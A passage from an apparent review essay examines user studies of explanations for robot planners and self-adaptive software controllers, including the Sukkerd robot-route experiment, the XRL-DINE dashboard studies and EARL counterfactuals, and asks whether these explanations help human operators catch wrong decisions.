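3. It solves the planning problem again. The target becomes a constraint, travel time drops to a very small weight in the total cost, and the other weights stay as they were.
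4. It compares the new plan with the original one, quality by quality.

Step 3 produces the plan that meets the travel time target while worsening safety and intrusiveness as little as possible. This plan is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan is better in one quality without being worse in another. The software then repeats the steps for collisions and for intrusiveness, so a person sees up to three alternatives. If no plan can improve a quality, the software explains that the quality already has its best possible value.

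Sukkerd and colleagues keep the alternatives easy to understand in two ways. Planning under a constraint can produce a plan that chooses at random between two corridors, so they add yes-or-no variables that force the planner to choose one action in each state. They also let the designer set an ambitious target and penalise the planner for missing it, because an alternative that saves only three seconds would teach people little about the trade-off.

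A template turns the comparison into text. In an example from Garlan's slides, the robot plans a route that takes 5 minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions and some intrusion. The explanation compares this with a 4-minute route that has 0.4 expected collisions and would make the robot very intrusive. The robot rejected the faster route because the time saved was "not worth" the increase in expected collisions and intrusiveness.

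People who know their own priorities can check that judgement. Suppose they value time at $1 per second, a collision at $100, and the extra intrusion at $20. The faster route saves them $60 and costs them 0.2 × $100 + $20 = $40, so the robot has chosen the wrong route for them. If a collision costs them $300, the faster route costs $80 to save $60, and the robot was right to reject it. An operator can't make this check with the sentence that XRL-DINE produced for the SWIM controller at step 13, because it names the two conflicting goals but gives no amounts.

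An alternative that fits the person's own priorities better proves that the robot's plan isn't the best one. If none of the alternatives fits better, the plan may still be wrong, because the software may not have shown a better route.

### The experiment

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had to be in the United States or Canada, have a long record of approved work, and pass a test on applying a set of priorities to a plan. The researchers gave each worker a cost profile, which set a dollar price for each unit of travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and told them to treat these prices as their own preferences.

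Each participant saw three building maps, each with a route that the robot proposed. For each route, they answered whether it was the best available for their cost profile and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. There were 16 cost profiles with three scenarios each, or 48 different questions. In 24 of these, the robot had planned with the participant's cost profile, so its route was the best one. In the other 24, it had planned with randomly chosen weights that didn't match the profile, and a better route existed.

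Participants in the control group saw the route on the map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Participants in the treatment group also saw the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. As a check, everyone had to work out the total cost of each proposed route, with a calculator if they wanted, and judge one extra, easy scenario. Seven people failed these checks, which left 49 in the control group and 50 in the treatment group, with 297 answers in total.

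The same person answered three questions, and several people answered each question, so the answers aren't independent. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore used mixed-effects regression, which allows some participants to be better at the task than others and some questions to be harder than others. They found that:

- The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with explanations (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12).
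- The odds of a correct answer on a wrong plan were 0.36 times those on a right plan (0.19 to 0.70), across both groups.
- Confidence was 0.42 points higher with explanations (0.09 to 0.74) on the scale from 0 to 4.

Sukkerd and colleagues also combined correctness and confidence into a score from −4 to +4, in which confident wrong answers score lowest. Explanations raised the score by 1.72 points (1.03 to 2.42), and wrong plans lowered it by 1.10. In their model, the average score on wrong plans without explanations is about −0.2, which means that participants' wrong answers, weighted by confidence, slightly outweighed their correct ones.

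### What "3.8 times" means

In their discussion, Sukkerd and colleagues write that people with explanations were "3.8 times more likely to be correct", and Garlan's slides repeat the phrase. But 3.8 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and 80% means odds of 4. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4 but the probability by only 1.6. The phrase can't be literally true here, because people without explanations were already right more than half the time, and 3.8 times that would be more than 100%.

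The log-odds of a correct answer are 0.75 for a right plan without explanations. Explanations add 1.34, and a wrong plan subtracts 1.01. The percentages, d′ and criterion in the table are calculated from these published coefficients for a typical participant and a question of typical difficulty, and don't appear in the paper.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong plan | 56% | 25% |
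| Rejects a wrong plan (hit) | 44% | 75% |
| Rejects a right plan (false alarm) | 32% | 11% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Criterion c | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Confidence on a wrong plan (0 to 4) | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Explanations made participants about 1.7 times as likely to answer correctly when the plan was wrong, and about 1.3 times as likely when it was right. Without explanations, a typical participant could hardly tell wrong plans from right ones and accepted more than half of the wrong ones. With explanations, a typical participant accepted a quarter of the wrong plans. If the true odds ratio were at the lower end of its confidence interval, people with explanations would still accept about 39% of wrong plans, and at the upper end about 15%.

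The increase in d′ is the most interesting result for oversight, because it can't come only from people becoming more suspicious or more trusting. Participants rejected more wrong plans and fewer right ones. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, by contrast, explanations moved the criterion and left d′ about the same.

The almost unchanged criterion in the table deserves less weight, because the regression model more or less guarantees it. In the model, explanations multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for right and wrong plans, so the extra rejections of wrong plans and the extra acceptances of right ones balance out. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether explanations helped more with one kind of plan than the other, found no significant difference, and left this interaction out of the final model. With 297 answers, the test could have missed a moderate difference. If explanations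 helped more with right plans than wrong ones, acceptance of wrong plans fell by less than the table shows. Raw counts for each group and type of plan would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the regression.

Garlan's slides include a chart of the control group's answers under the heading "Potential Overtrust When Unexplained". People in this group, who saw no explanations, tended to agree with the robot more often than they should have. According to the converted figures, a typical participant in this group would accept about 62% of the plans, when only 50% were right.

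### Why did the explanations work?

Unlike the control group, the treatment group received the alternative routes with their numbers and the robot's reason for rejecting them. The alternatives probably accounted for most of the benefit. People have to compare a plan with others to tell whether it is the best available. The control group had to find other routes on the map, estimate how long each would take, and guess the chance of a collision, while the treatment group could multiply a few numbers by the prices in their cost profile. A third group given the alternatives without the robot's reasons would have shown how much the reasons added.

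The reasons always supported the robot's choice, even when it was wrong. For example, a participant who valued speed would read that saving a minute wasn't worth the additional risk. This might have persuaded people to accept bad plans, but they could also see the numbers beside it, and most of the time they disagreed with the robot. The alternatives therefore helped people recognise one kind of failure.

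In that kind of failure, the robot's weights differ from the person's. The robot had accurate information about the map, the obstacles and the chances of collision, and its explanations accurately described the consequences of every route. A system that has its facts wrong would produce alternatives containing the same mistake. For instance, if the SWIM controller misread the response time, it would use the wrong value to compare three servers with four, and the operator would see a clear but misleading trade-off. The method can reveal wrong goals, but operators need another source of information to catch wrong facts.

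### Limits of the result

The explanations made people better at spotting wrong plans, but people were no less confident when judging wrong plans than right ones (p = 0.89). A site's owner therefore couldn't rely on operators to ask for a second opinion in the cases that need it. The explanations also raised confidence in general, and the regression doesn't show how confident people were in the answers they still got wrong.

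The experiment assigned participants their preferences as a price for each second and each collision, so they could calculate the one correct answer. Real operators rarely have such exact preferences. Someone who runs a web shop may know that slow pages lose customers without being able to say what a tenth of a second is worth, and may only discover what they prefer when they see the options. Assigned preferences make the experiment informative because answers can be scored as right or wrong, but they probably also make the explanations look more useful than they would be to people with vaguer goals.

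Participants judged whether a better route existed, but they didn't have to choose one or repair the plan, and no robot set off while they were deciding. Sukkerd and colleagues measured correctness and confidence, not response time. The setup was closer to a human in the loop than on the loop, since participants saw every plan before the robot carried it out and had nothing else to watch. They were crowd workers with a calculator, not trained operators.

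Half of the plans in the study were wrong, which is far more than an operator would expect from a deployed system. If the rates in the table held for a controller that makes 100 decisions, 10 of them wrong, a typical person without explanations would catch about 4 of the 10 and needlessly reject 29 of the 90 right ones. With explanations, they would catch 7 or 8 and needlessly reject 10. The share of rejections that are justified would rise from 13% to 43%, so even with good explanations most rejections would be mistaken. Using the invented losses from the earlier SWIM example, where a missed error counts as a loss of 20 and a needless veto as a loss of 1, the total loss would fall from about 142 to 61. Vetoing everything would lose 90, so a typical person would do better than a blanket veto only with explanations.

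But the rates may not hold when wrong plans are rare. Participants saw a wrong plan in about half the scenarios, so they had good reason to check each one carefully. Operators who haven't seen a mistake for a week may not read the alternatives at all, and may need much stronger evidence before they object. A test in which at most one plan in ten is wrong would show how much of the benefit remains.

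### Studies with no wrong plans to reject

Other experiments with contrastive explanations of plans have mostly collected ratings. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) also used a robot, an MDP and 100 Mechanical Turk workers, so the two studies are easy to compare. Each worker saw three grid maps, each with a route, and seven ways of explaining the route, including no explanation. They rated on a five-point scale how well they understood the information and how much they trusted it to be correct. Chen and colleagues also measured how long workers spent on each explanation, to indicate cognitive burden.

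The explanations combined three ingredients from research on how people explain things to each other:

- **Selectiveness** means explaining only the critical decisions, where the best and worst available moves lead to very different results. At one square of the example map, moving east leaves an expected distance of 5.7 squares to the destination and moving south leaves 9.7, so the choice there is worth explaining.
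- **Responsibility** means stating how much a move contributes to the result, for example that it leads to the shortest route.
- **Constrictiveness** means stating how many choices a move leaves open, for example that it leads to the most flexible route.

Giving a reason of either kind raised self-rated understanding, and responsibility also raised trust. Leaving out the less critical moves saved time but lowered understanding and trust. Chen and colleagues had predicted that combining all three ingredients would raise understanding. It did not, although people needed much less time for the combined explanation than for a plain list of every move. They still conclude that contrastive explanations improve understanding and trust overall and reduce the burden.

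The study can't show whether these explanations would help someone reject a bad route, because every route in it was optimal. The template "because it leads to the shortest route" might well raise trust just as much when the route isn't the shortest. Saving time could help an operator who has a minute to veto a server, but only if they still catch the mistakes, which the study didn't test.

The F-test that Chen and colleagues report also makes the differences between explanations look more certain than they are. Its 2,093 degrees of freedom result from treating all 2,100 ratings (100 people × 3 maps × 7 explanations) as independent, but ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other. Sukkerd and colleagues corrected for this, though they had far fewer answers.

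A more recent study suggests that contrastive explanations may not even raise trust compared with no explanation. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied software agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. He analysed answers from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Median trust on a five-point scale was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

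Winikoff also asked in each scenario whether the system had done what it should, which is close to the question an overseer has to answer. In two of the six scenarios, people with full explanations were significantly less convinced that it had than people with none. Winikoff regards the systems as trustworthy, so he treats the doubt as a drawback and warns that long or poor explanations can reduce trust. In signal detection terms, he measured something like false alarms, where people doubt a system that acted correctly, but not hits, where they doubt one that acted wrongly.

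His method shows a risk of contrastive explanations that the robot experiment couldn't reveal. These explanations are shorter because they leave out whatever the chosen action and its alternative have in common. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the staff kitchen. Asked why it fetched the card, it gives six reasons, one of which is that a colleague named Ann, whose office has a better coffee machine, is not in. Asked why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, it gives two: it had its own card, and it prefers using that to borrowing. If Ann is in her office after all, a person can notice the mistake from the six reasons but not from the two, because Ann has no bearing on whose card to use. Similarly, an operator who asks a SWIM controller why it added one server rather than two would not learn that it had mistaken bots for customers, since both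 options rest on the same mistake.

*A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) tested contrastive questions in an application that schedules a home battery and appliances around changing electricity prices. Users in the treatment group could ask for a different arrangement, and the software made a new plan with that requirement and showed both schedules. Among 128 online participants, the treatment group was more satisfied with the recommended schedule, tended to understand it better and found it more helpful. But satisfaction is an awkward measure of oversight, because someone who learns from the comparison that the recommended schedule doesn't suit them should be less satisfied with it.

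### Which alternative should the explanation discuss?

Sukkerd and colleagues let the software choose the alternatives, but people often have their own in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected every question the plans prompted. In 151 of the 168 questions (89.9%), participants asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. In 75, the most common type, they asked why the plan included some action at all. In another 35, they named the action they had expected instead.

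If the software compares its plan with an alternative the person didn't have in mind, the explanation may not answer their question. Winikoff suspects this happened in a scenario where the contrastive explanation compared using a spatula to flip a pancake with tossing it in the air. People preferred the full explanation, possibly because they had never considered tossing the pancake and wanted to know why the robot flipped it at that moment. Garlan's slides outline a planned version of the robot experiment in which participants point to a route and ask why the robot didn't take it.

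Krarup and colleagues built a tool that turns the user's question into a constraint, such as "use the other truck". The planner solves the restricted problem, and the user compares the two plans. A constraint can never improve on an optimal plan, but planners can run out of time before they find the optimum, and forcing them to search elsewhere sometimes produces a better plan. When Krarup and colleagues generated questions automatically for harder test problems, many of the restricted plans beat the originals. The largest improvement shortened a plan lasting 256 units by about 85. Asking "why not?" can therefore expose a plan that is wrong by the planner's own criteria, as well as one that ignores what the user wants.

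Their evaluation with users didn't test whether people find such plans. Twenty volunteers explored a warehouse plan, and the half who saw the differences between plans highlighted rated their satisfaction with the explanations at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others. The volunteers spent an average of about 24 minutes on the 13-step plan. That may be reasonable when somebody approves a plan a day in advance, but it is too long for an operator who has a minute to stop a change.

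People can also see that one plan is worse than another without knowing why. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people pairs of plans or problems and told them that an added restriction had made the result worse or impossible. The participants wrote 160 explanations of why. In 94% of these, they pointed to some detail of the problem that the researchers could remove to see whether the difference disappeared. The researchers call this an abstraction. For example, if a truck takes a longer route because it is too heavy for a bridge, removing the weight limit makes the two plans equally good, which shows that the limit caused the difference.

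Most of the explanations (123 of 160) gave a cause like this instead of only describing how the plans differ. Causes could be useful to overseers because they can check them. For example, an operator who reads that a detour is due to a weight limit may know that the bridge was strengthened last month, whereas one who reads only that the detour adds ten minutes can only decide whether ten minutes matter. In the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, the robot's explanations described consequences but not causes of this kind.

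People's own reasons weren't always correct, however. Of the 265 details the researchers extracted, 48 had no effect on the difference between the plans. In a task about a satellite, many participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second camera, although the satellite could do that while doing something else. They made this mistake even though they had the full task description and already knew which plan was worse. An operator who correctly rejects a plan for a mistaken reason may then change something that wasn't causing the problem.

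## What have studies of explained self-adaptive software measured?

Sukkerd and colleagues deliberately made half of the robot's routes wrong so they could count how many errors people caught. Researchers who explain software that adapts while it runs have mostly measured other things. XRL-DINE, the dashboard that explains the SWIM controller's choices, is a useful case because its developers have evaluated it three times. Feit and colleagues first demonstrated it on SWIM without participants. Metzger and colleagues then asked 54 people to answer questions using it, and later compared people who had the dashboard with people who didn't.

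### What the dashboard draws attention to

The XRL-DINE dashboard shows the site's measurements, the rewards and the chosen actions along a timeline, with bar charts for any step the user selects. It flags a decision as uncertain when the network for one of the three goals scored another action higher than the chosen one by more than a set threshold. Metzger and colleagues tried different thresholds on 62,000 steps of SWIM data, and the share of decisions flagged ranged from almost none to all. They treat the number of flags as an indicator of mental effort, and users can adjust that number depending on whether they want a rough overview or a detailed look.

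A flag marks a conflict between goals, which is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a faulty sensor halves the response time that the controller reads. All three networks receive the same false value, so they may well agree that nothing needs to change, and the decision gets no flag. An operator who looked only at flagged decisions would miss this error. Many flags would also mark ordinary trade-offs in which the controller gave up some revenue for good reason.

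The dashboard also marks steps at which every available action seems likely to help a goal, or every one seems likely to harm it. To find these steps, XRL-DINE trains another network that predicts the site's next state after each possible action. An operator considering a veto would want to see these predictions, but the dashboard uses them only to place the marks.

### Eight questions for 54 people

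Metzger and colleagues ran their first study as an online questionnaire in January and February 2023. Participants read an introduction to SWIM, its goals, the controller's actions and their usual effects, and then answered control questions on this material. Next they explored a dashboard covering 21 steps of the controller's behaviour and answered eight single-choice questions. These covered why the system was in a particular state, why the controller had chosen one action over another, how certain it had been, and which goals it was pursuing.

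On average, participants answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with the 21% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about 70% of the answers. That is a good result for a dashboard that few of them can have seen before, and it shows that people can extract information from it.

Scores were lowest, at 72%, for questions about why the controller had chosen one action over another, compared with 80% for questions about the system's state and 77% for questions about goals. For two of the choice questions, only 61% and 63% of answers were correct. These questions come closest to oversight because an overseer also has to think about alternatives, but none was about whether the controller had chosen well.

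Participants were also slower than the paper suggests. Metzger and colleagues report an average efficiency of 0.67 correct answers per minute, which they describe as two-thirds of a minute per correct answer, but it is actually a minute and a half. Participants spent 77 seconds on the average question, two minutes on one of the two difficult questions, and a minute and a half on the other. These times include reading the question, but an operator who has 60 seconds to stop a new SWIM server would still often run out of time before working out why the controller ordered it.

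### Who took part, and who dropped out

The second author invited software engineers by e-mail or in person. Of the participants, 82% came from academia, including 45% who were bachelor's or master's students. Only 11%, or about six people, worked in industry. Metzger and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between degrees or job types, but with so few people from industry, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

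Another 23 people, 30% of those who started the questionnaire, didn't finish it, and the 76% excludes their answers. If some of them gave up because they couldn't make sense of the dashboard, the true figure for people who try to use it is lower.

Only 22 of the 54 participants correctly answered all the control questions about the goals, actions and dashboard, although they could reread the introduction at any time. Properly trained operators would presumably do better. Metzger and colleagues kept everyone in the main analysis and also reported the 22 separately. Those 22 scored 82%, six points above the whole group, and the gap is small enough that careless readers can't explain the overall result.

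After the questions, participants rated XRL-DINE with the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard questionnaire on perceived usefulness and ease of use. For usefulness, 64% of the ratings were positive and 15% negative. For ease of use, 53% were positive and 28% negative, and almost a third of participants had trouble learning to operate the dashboard. The highest-rated statement, with 72% positive answers, was that the dashboard would make it easier to do one's job. Nearly half of the participants were students, so many of them probably had to imagine a job when they answered. Some participants also knew the researcher who invited them, had met him, or had received a personal e-mail from him, and such contact tends to make people rate more generously.

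### Would a control group have been unfair?

Everyone in the first study had the XRL-DINE dashboard. Metzger and colleagues left out a control group because they argue that engineers can't understand a neural-network controller without help. People without the dashboard could only guess, they say, so comparing the two groups would measure only "the degree of unfairness". They compared the scores with random answers instead.

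The argument is convincing for some of the questions, since nobody can tell from the request rate how certain a network was at a given step. But participants had also read about the goals, the actions the controller could take and the usual effects of those actions. Someone who knows that servers cost money can work out which goal favours removing one. Metzger and colleagues themselves remark that someone with some domain knowledge might expect the alternatives that the separate networks suggest. Participants could probably also answer some of the questions about the system's state from the timeline of measurements and actions, which is monitoring and not explanation.

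People without the dashboard would therefore probably have scored more than the 21% expected from guessing. If common sense let them rule out half of the options, they would score about 42%, and the benefit of the dashboard would shrink from 55 percentage points to 34. The 42% is only an illustration, but the study provides no data for estimating the real figure. Metzger and colleagues nevertheless write that they measured a positive effect of XRL-DINE for all participants. Measuring an effect would require comparing people with and without the dashboard, and every participant had it.

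Calling the comparison "unfair" is also odd, since nobody is grading the control group. A control group would test Metzger and colleagues' claim that people without help can only guess. If they are right, it would score about 21%. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a condition without explanations in every study for this reason, to check whether people's performance is close to random or biased in some cases.

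The objection is much weaker when the question is about oversight. People without explanations can't see inside the network, but they can see response times rise after the controller shuts down two servers, and that may be enough to justify a veto. In the robot experiment, the people without explanations were right more than half the time, so they were a usable control group with a lot of room to improve.

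A similar control for XRL-DINE would be the same dashboard with its measurements and actions but without the bar charts, flags and sentences. Any difference would then come from the explanations, not the timeline. Metzger and colleagues suggest related comparisons for later work, either between parts of the dashboard or between XRL-DINE and the two older techniques it combines. One technique splits rewards by goal, and the other picks out noteworthy moments.

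### The published version

In the September 2024 version in *ACM Transactions on Autonomous and Adaptive Systems*, Metzger and colleagues ran the comparison they had called unfair. They split 73 software engineers into a treatment group that could use XRL-DINE and a control group that could not. They analysed how well participants answered concrete questions about the controller's decisions, how confident they were in their answers, how useful and easy to use they found XRL-DINE, and which parts of the dashboard they used. The abstract does not include scores.

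The new design fixes the main weakness of the first by replacing an imaginary guesser with real people. However, it evaluates the dashboard as a whole. Usage records can suggest which parts people found worth looking at, but someone may look at a chart often because it is confusing.

Measuring operators' confidence is useful for studying oversight if researchers compare it with correctness, because an operator who feels sure of a wrong answer won't ask for a second opinion. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* proposes testing whether people's accuracy in debugging correlates with their confidence, and adds that people's beliefs about an explanation should ideally match how well it works.

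In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) showed people explanations of agents playing the video game *Ms. Pacman* and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Only one of the four explanation methods they tested led to better-than-random accuracy. People were generally overconfident in their choices. For each method, accuracy did not correlate with how easy people found the task or how well they thought they understood the explanation.

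Beating random answers is harder than it sounds, which makes XRL-DINE's 76% more impressive. The comparison isn't quite fair to the other methods, though, because XRL-DINE labels its charts with the names of the goals. Its favourable ratings for usefulness and ease of use are weak evidence that people understood the controller, since somebody who finds the dashboard easy may have overlooked what is difficult about it.

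### No bad adaptation to find

Both versions of the study measured comprehension by scoring answers to questions about how the controller decides. In the first, participants took the role of an engineer who wants to understand the controller, and they looked at its behaviour after its learning had settled. Neither version asked participants to spot or override a bad adaptation, and a participant can correctly name the goal behind a decision whether or not the decision was good.

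Metzger and colleagues present debugging as a main purpose of XRL-DINE. In their SWIM example, an engineer who dislikes the strategy of lowering the dimmer could see from the bar chart that adding a server came a close second, then change the weights to make the controller choose that instead. This is a plausible account of how an explanation could lead to a correction, but the first study covers only the reading of the chart. Participants did not have to object to the strategy, decide that the weights were at fault, choose new ones, or check that the new controller behaved better.

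Participants could not have judged whether the controller was optimizing for the wrong thing, because Metzger and colleagues withheld the reward function. Withholding it was reasonable, since the weights would have given away the answers to the questions about goals. In a test of oversight, however, participants should know what the site's owner wants, as people in the robot experiment did from their cost profiles, and have to work out whether the controller is pursuing it.

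Some researchers have chosen a more suitable outcome. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) reports a test of whether an explanation system called LangXRL helps developers detect abnormal behaviour in agents trained by reinforcement learning. The 14 participants were seven developers of such agents (four engineers, two graduate students and a professor) and seven end users of the agents those developers had built. In one of the two tasks, the agents command a team of units in a battle game. Every participant did both tasks, so that familiarity with one would not decide the results.

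Detecting abnormal behaviour is much closer to what an operator does than naming the dominant goal. But with seven developers, one person's success or failure shifts the group's score by 14 percentage points. The study compared LangXRL with another method that explains in words and, like the first XRL-DINE study, had no control group without explanations. It can therefore show which method's explanations are better, but not whether either method is better than no explanation.

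### Scores that a computer can calculate

Other evaluations have no participants. After the first user study, Metzger and colleagues proposed making XRL-DINE conversational, since people usually explain things to each other by talking. The same group then built a chatbot, described in *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023). They tested the fidelity (whether they are true to the controller) and stability (whether they stay consistent) of its explanations for an example system.

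Fidelity matters because a fluent but false account of the controller's reasons would leave an overseer worse off, but it is only a minimum requirement. A chatbot that correctly reports that the controller shut down two servers to save money gets a perfect fidelity score even if the shutdown was a mistake. Only testing with people can show whether anyone reading that report would object to the shutdown.

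Gajcin and colleagues also evaluated their explanations without participants. Their August 2026 paper presents EARL, a software library that produces counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar situation in which the controller would have acted differently. For example, if a bike-sharing controller moves bicycles from one docking station to another, the explanation might describe the same afternoon with more bicycles at the second station.

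They trained a controller for five simulated stations and picked 100 of the 306 situations it met, choosing those in which the best and worst actions led to very different results. Then they ran four methods of finding counterfactuals and compared them on time, similarity to the original situation, plausibility and variety. The following figures are averages, except for the last column:

| Method | Time per explanation | Share of features changed | Plausible explanations |
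|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL generates a similar situation after about 16 hours of training on recorded data. The RACCER methods search the simulation for situations that could really occur. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the present, and RACCER-Rewind changes something in the recent past.

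The controller's input has 38 features, such as the number of bicycles at each station and the weather. A typical GANterfactual-RL explanation changes about 26 of them, and even the method that alters the fewest features alters about 12. Knowing that the controller would have acted differently if 26 features had been different doesn't help an operator much in judging whether it was right. In 18% of cases, GANterfactual-RL also produces an impossible situation, such as a station holding more bicycles than it has room for.

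The scores also conflict. The fastest method is the least plausible and changes the most, and the one that changes the least takes over three minutes. Gajcin and colleagues advise developers to weigh training time against generation time. An operator might be happy to wait 35 seconds for a counterfactual that exposes a bad transfer, or might find that none of the four exposes anything, and the scores don't distinguish these cases. Gajcin and colleagues list the lack of a measure of usefulness to end users as a limitation and call for user studies.

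Their choice of questions also limits what an operator could learn. They accepted any situation that would have changed the controller's action, whichever action it led to. The explanations therefore answer "what would have made it act differently?", which may not be the operator's question. An operator who wonders why the bicycles went to station 4 rather than station 3 may be shown a situation in which they would have gone to station 1.

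Counterfactuals of this kind would also not easily reveal a badly chosen goal. The bike-sharing controller loses 100 points for a shortage of one bicycle and 0.01 points for moving one, so it will move thousands of bicycles to avoid a single shortage. Managers who have to pay for drivers and vans might find this absurd, but an explanation that lists the number of bicycles at each station doesn't show the ratio between the two penalties.

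### Assuming the benefit

Li, Adepu and colleagues, who warned that explaining can delay an operator's action, studied when a system should explain itself to an operator on the loop. They used a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely each outcome is in a mathematical model. In related work, summarised by Metzger and colleagues, Li and colleagues modelled the problem as a game in which the system, its environment and the operator take turns. One of the system's moves is to involve the operator, which carries a penalty so that the system doesn't do it all the time. The model checker calculates when the move is worth the penalty.

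Unlike most explanation research, this approach accounts for the operator's time. But the model checker relies on probabilities that someone enters, including how much an explanation improves the operator's decisions, and that value doesn't come from study participants.

A small invented example shows how much the decision to explain depends on that number. Suppose an operator judges 70% of the controller's difficult decisions correctly, each mistake adds 20 points to the loss, and the time needed for an explanation adds 2. Without explanations, the expected loss per decision is 0.3 × 20 = 6. If explanations raise the operator's accuracy to 85%, the loss is 0.15 × 20 + 2 = 5, and the system should explain. If they raise it only to 75%, the loss is 0.25 × 20 + 2 = 7, and it shouldn't. The break-even point is an improvement of 10 percentage points. If explanations make the operator more willing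 to accept the controller's mistakes and accuracy drops to 65%, the loss rises to 9.

An experimenter can use the calculation to decide how large an effect is worth looking for. The XRL-DINE studies don't show how much explanations improve operators' judgment of a controller's decisions, since an operator can answer questions about a controller more accurately without judging its decisions more accurately. Until somebody measures that improvement with operators, the model's recommendations on when to explain will depend on the modeller's guess about what explaining does.

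### Evaluation across 105 papers

The widest review of the field is by Beyer and colleagues (2026), who started from 507 search results up to April 2025 and kept 105 papers on systems that explain themselves or on closely related topics. Only 24 fit their definition of self-explainability, the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. They class 11 of the 24 as concepts or theory. The rest include proofs of concept such as a smart home that explains its behaviour to its residents and a model car that detects its own anomalies and sorts them by cause.

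They found that researchers mostly evaluate the explanations themselves, by checking whether they resemble a reference explanation or are complete, readable, coherent and not too complicated. Fidelity, accuracy and efficiency are also common measures. According to Beyer and colleagues, one reason researchers prefer calculated scores is that studies with people are slow, expensive and hard to organise, whereas developers can calculate scores while they are still building the system. Twenty-two of the 105 papers, including 5 of the 24 on self-explainability, list evaluation as future work.

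When researchers do involve people, the typical study asks them to do a task both with and without explanations, which at least provides a comparison. The order needs some care, because people usually do better the second time regardless of the explanations. The researchers then ask participants whether the explanations helped, or measure how much time or how many clicks they needed. Time and clicks can be misleading measures of oversight, because the quickest way to supervise a controller, with the fewest clicks, is to approve everything.

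The review covers more than self-adaptive software, which limits how far its findings apply here. Many of the 105 papers explain classifiers, for example for medical images, which produce one answer at a time and don't control anything. The search also required words such as "self-explanation" or "self-diagnosis", so it could miss work that explains an adaptive system without using such a word. XRL-DINE is not among the 24. A search designed around operators might find more studies with people, though nothing in the papers on XRL-DINE and EARL suggests that many of those studies would plant errors.

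Beyer and colleagues also propose six levels of self-explainability, from 0 for a system that explains nothing to 5 for one that can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to anyone concerned. Five of the working systems reach level 2, where a system recognises by itself which behaviour needs explaining and explains it without being asked, and none reaches a higher level.

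Level 2 is attractive for an operator on the loop because nobody can read an explanation of every decision, but it also lets the software choose what the operator looks at. An autonomous ferry, for example, might explain every change of course but give no explanation when it fails to turn for a small boat that its sensors haven't picked up. A study that only rated the ferry's explanations would miss this failure. Testing oversight of such a system means including decisions that the software left unexplained and checking whether the operator noticed them.

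## Do explanations help people improve a plan or recover from a failure?

Few evaluations of self-adaptive software ask participants to change what the system does. Researchers in planning and robotics, however, have scored what people did after reading an explanation, such as finding a better plan or choosing a remedy for a robot that had stopped. These scores measure whether a person can replace a bad decision with a better one, which is one part of oversight quality. They mostly don't measure whether the person would have noticed the bad decision, because participants knew from the start that the plan could be improved or that the robot had failed.

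### Explaining which goals conflict

People often don't know exactly what they want from a plan until they see one. In iterative planning, the user picks some goals, looks at the plan the software makes, then changes the goals and tries again. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) adds explanations to this cycle. Users can ask why the plan leaves out something they want, and the tool shows what they would have to give up to get it.

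To answer, the software looks for conflicts. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so they conflict. For a workable plan, the parent has to drop at least one goal from every conflict, which here means cooking or the match. If the match is worth 3 points to the parent, cooking 2 and shopping 1, the best plan drops cooking and scores 4. The software doesn't have these points, so the parent has to decide which goals to drop.

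Three goals are easy to sort out by hand, but the main task in Fouilhé and colleagues' study had 19 goals, 524,288 possible selections and 224 conflicts. People without explanations can still learn about conflicts by trying selections, since the tool reports when no plan exists. Explanations save some of that trial and error. Similarly, a SWIM operator might ask why the controller doesn't keep the dimmer at its maximum and learn that this would slow responses or increase the server bill.

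### From six researchers to a hundred people per task

Eifler and Hoffmann tried their tool on six planning researchers from a group at their own university, Saarland. The researchers knew the explanation method but not the task, which was to deliver five packages with two trucks and little fuel. Each goal was worth 1 to 3 points, and the best plan scored 14. Only three of the six could ask questions, and everyone had at most ten attempts.

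All three people with explanations reached 9 points, after an average of 6.3 attempts. Two of the three people without explanations used all ten attempts and averaged 8.5 points. The third gave up after five attempts, and Eifler and Hoffmann left that person out of the main comparison. Including that person lowers the group's average to 7.3.

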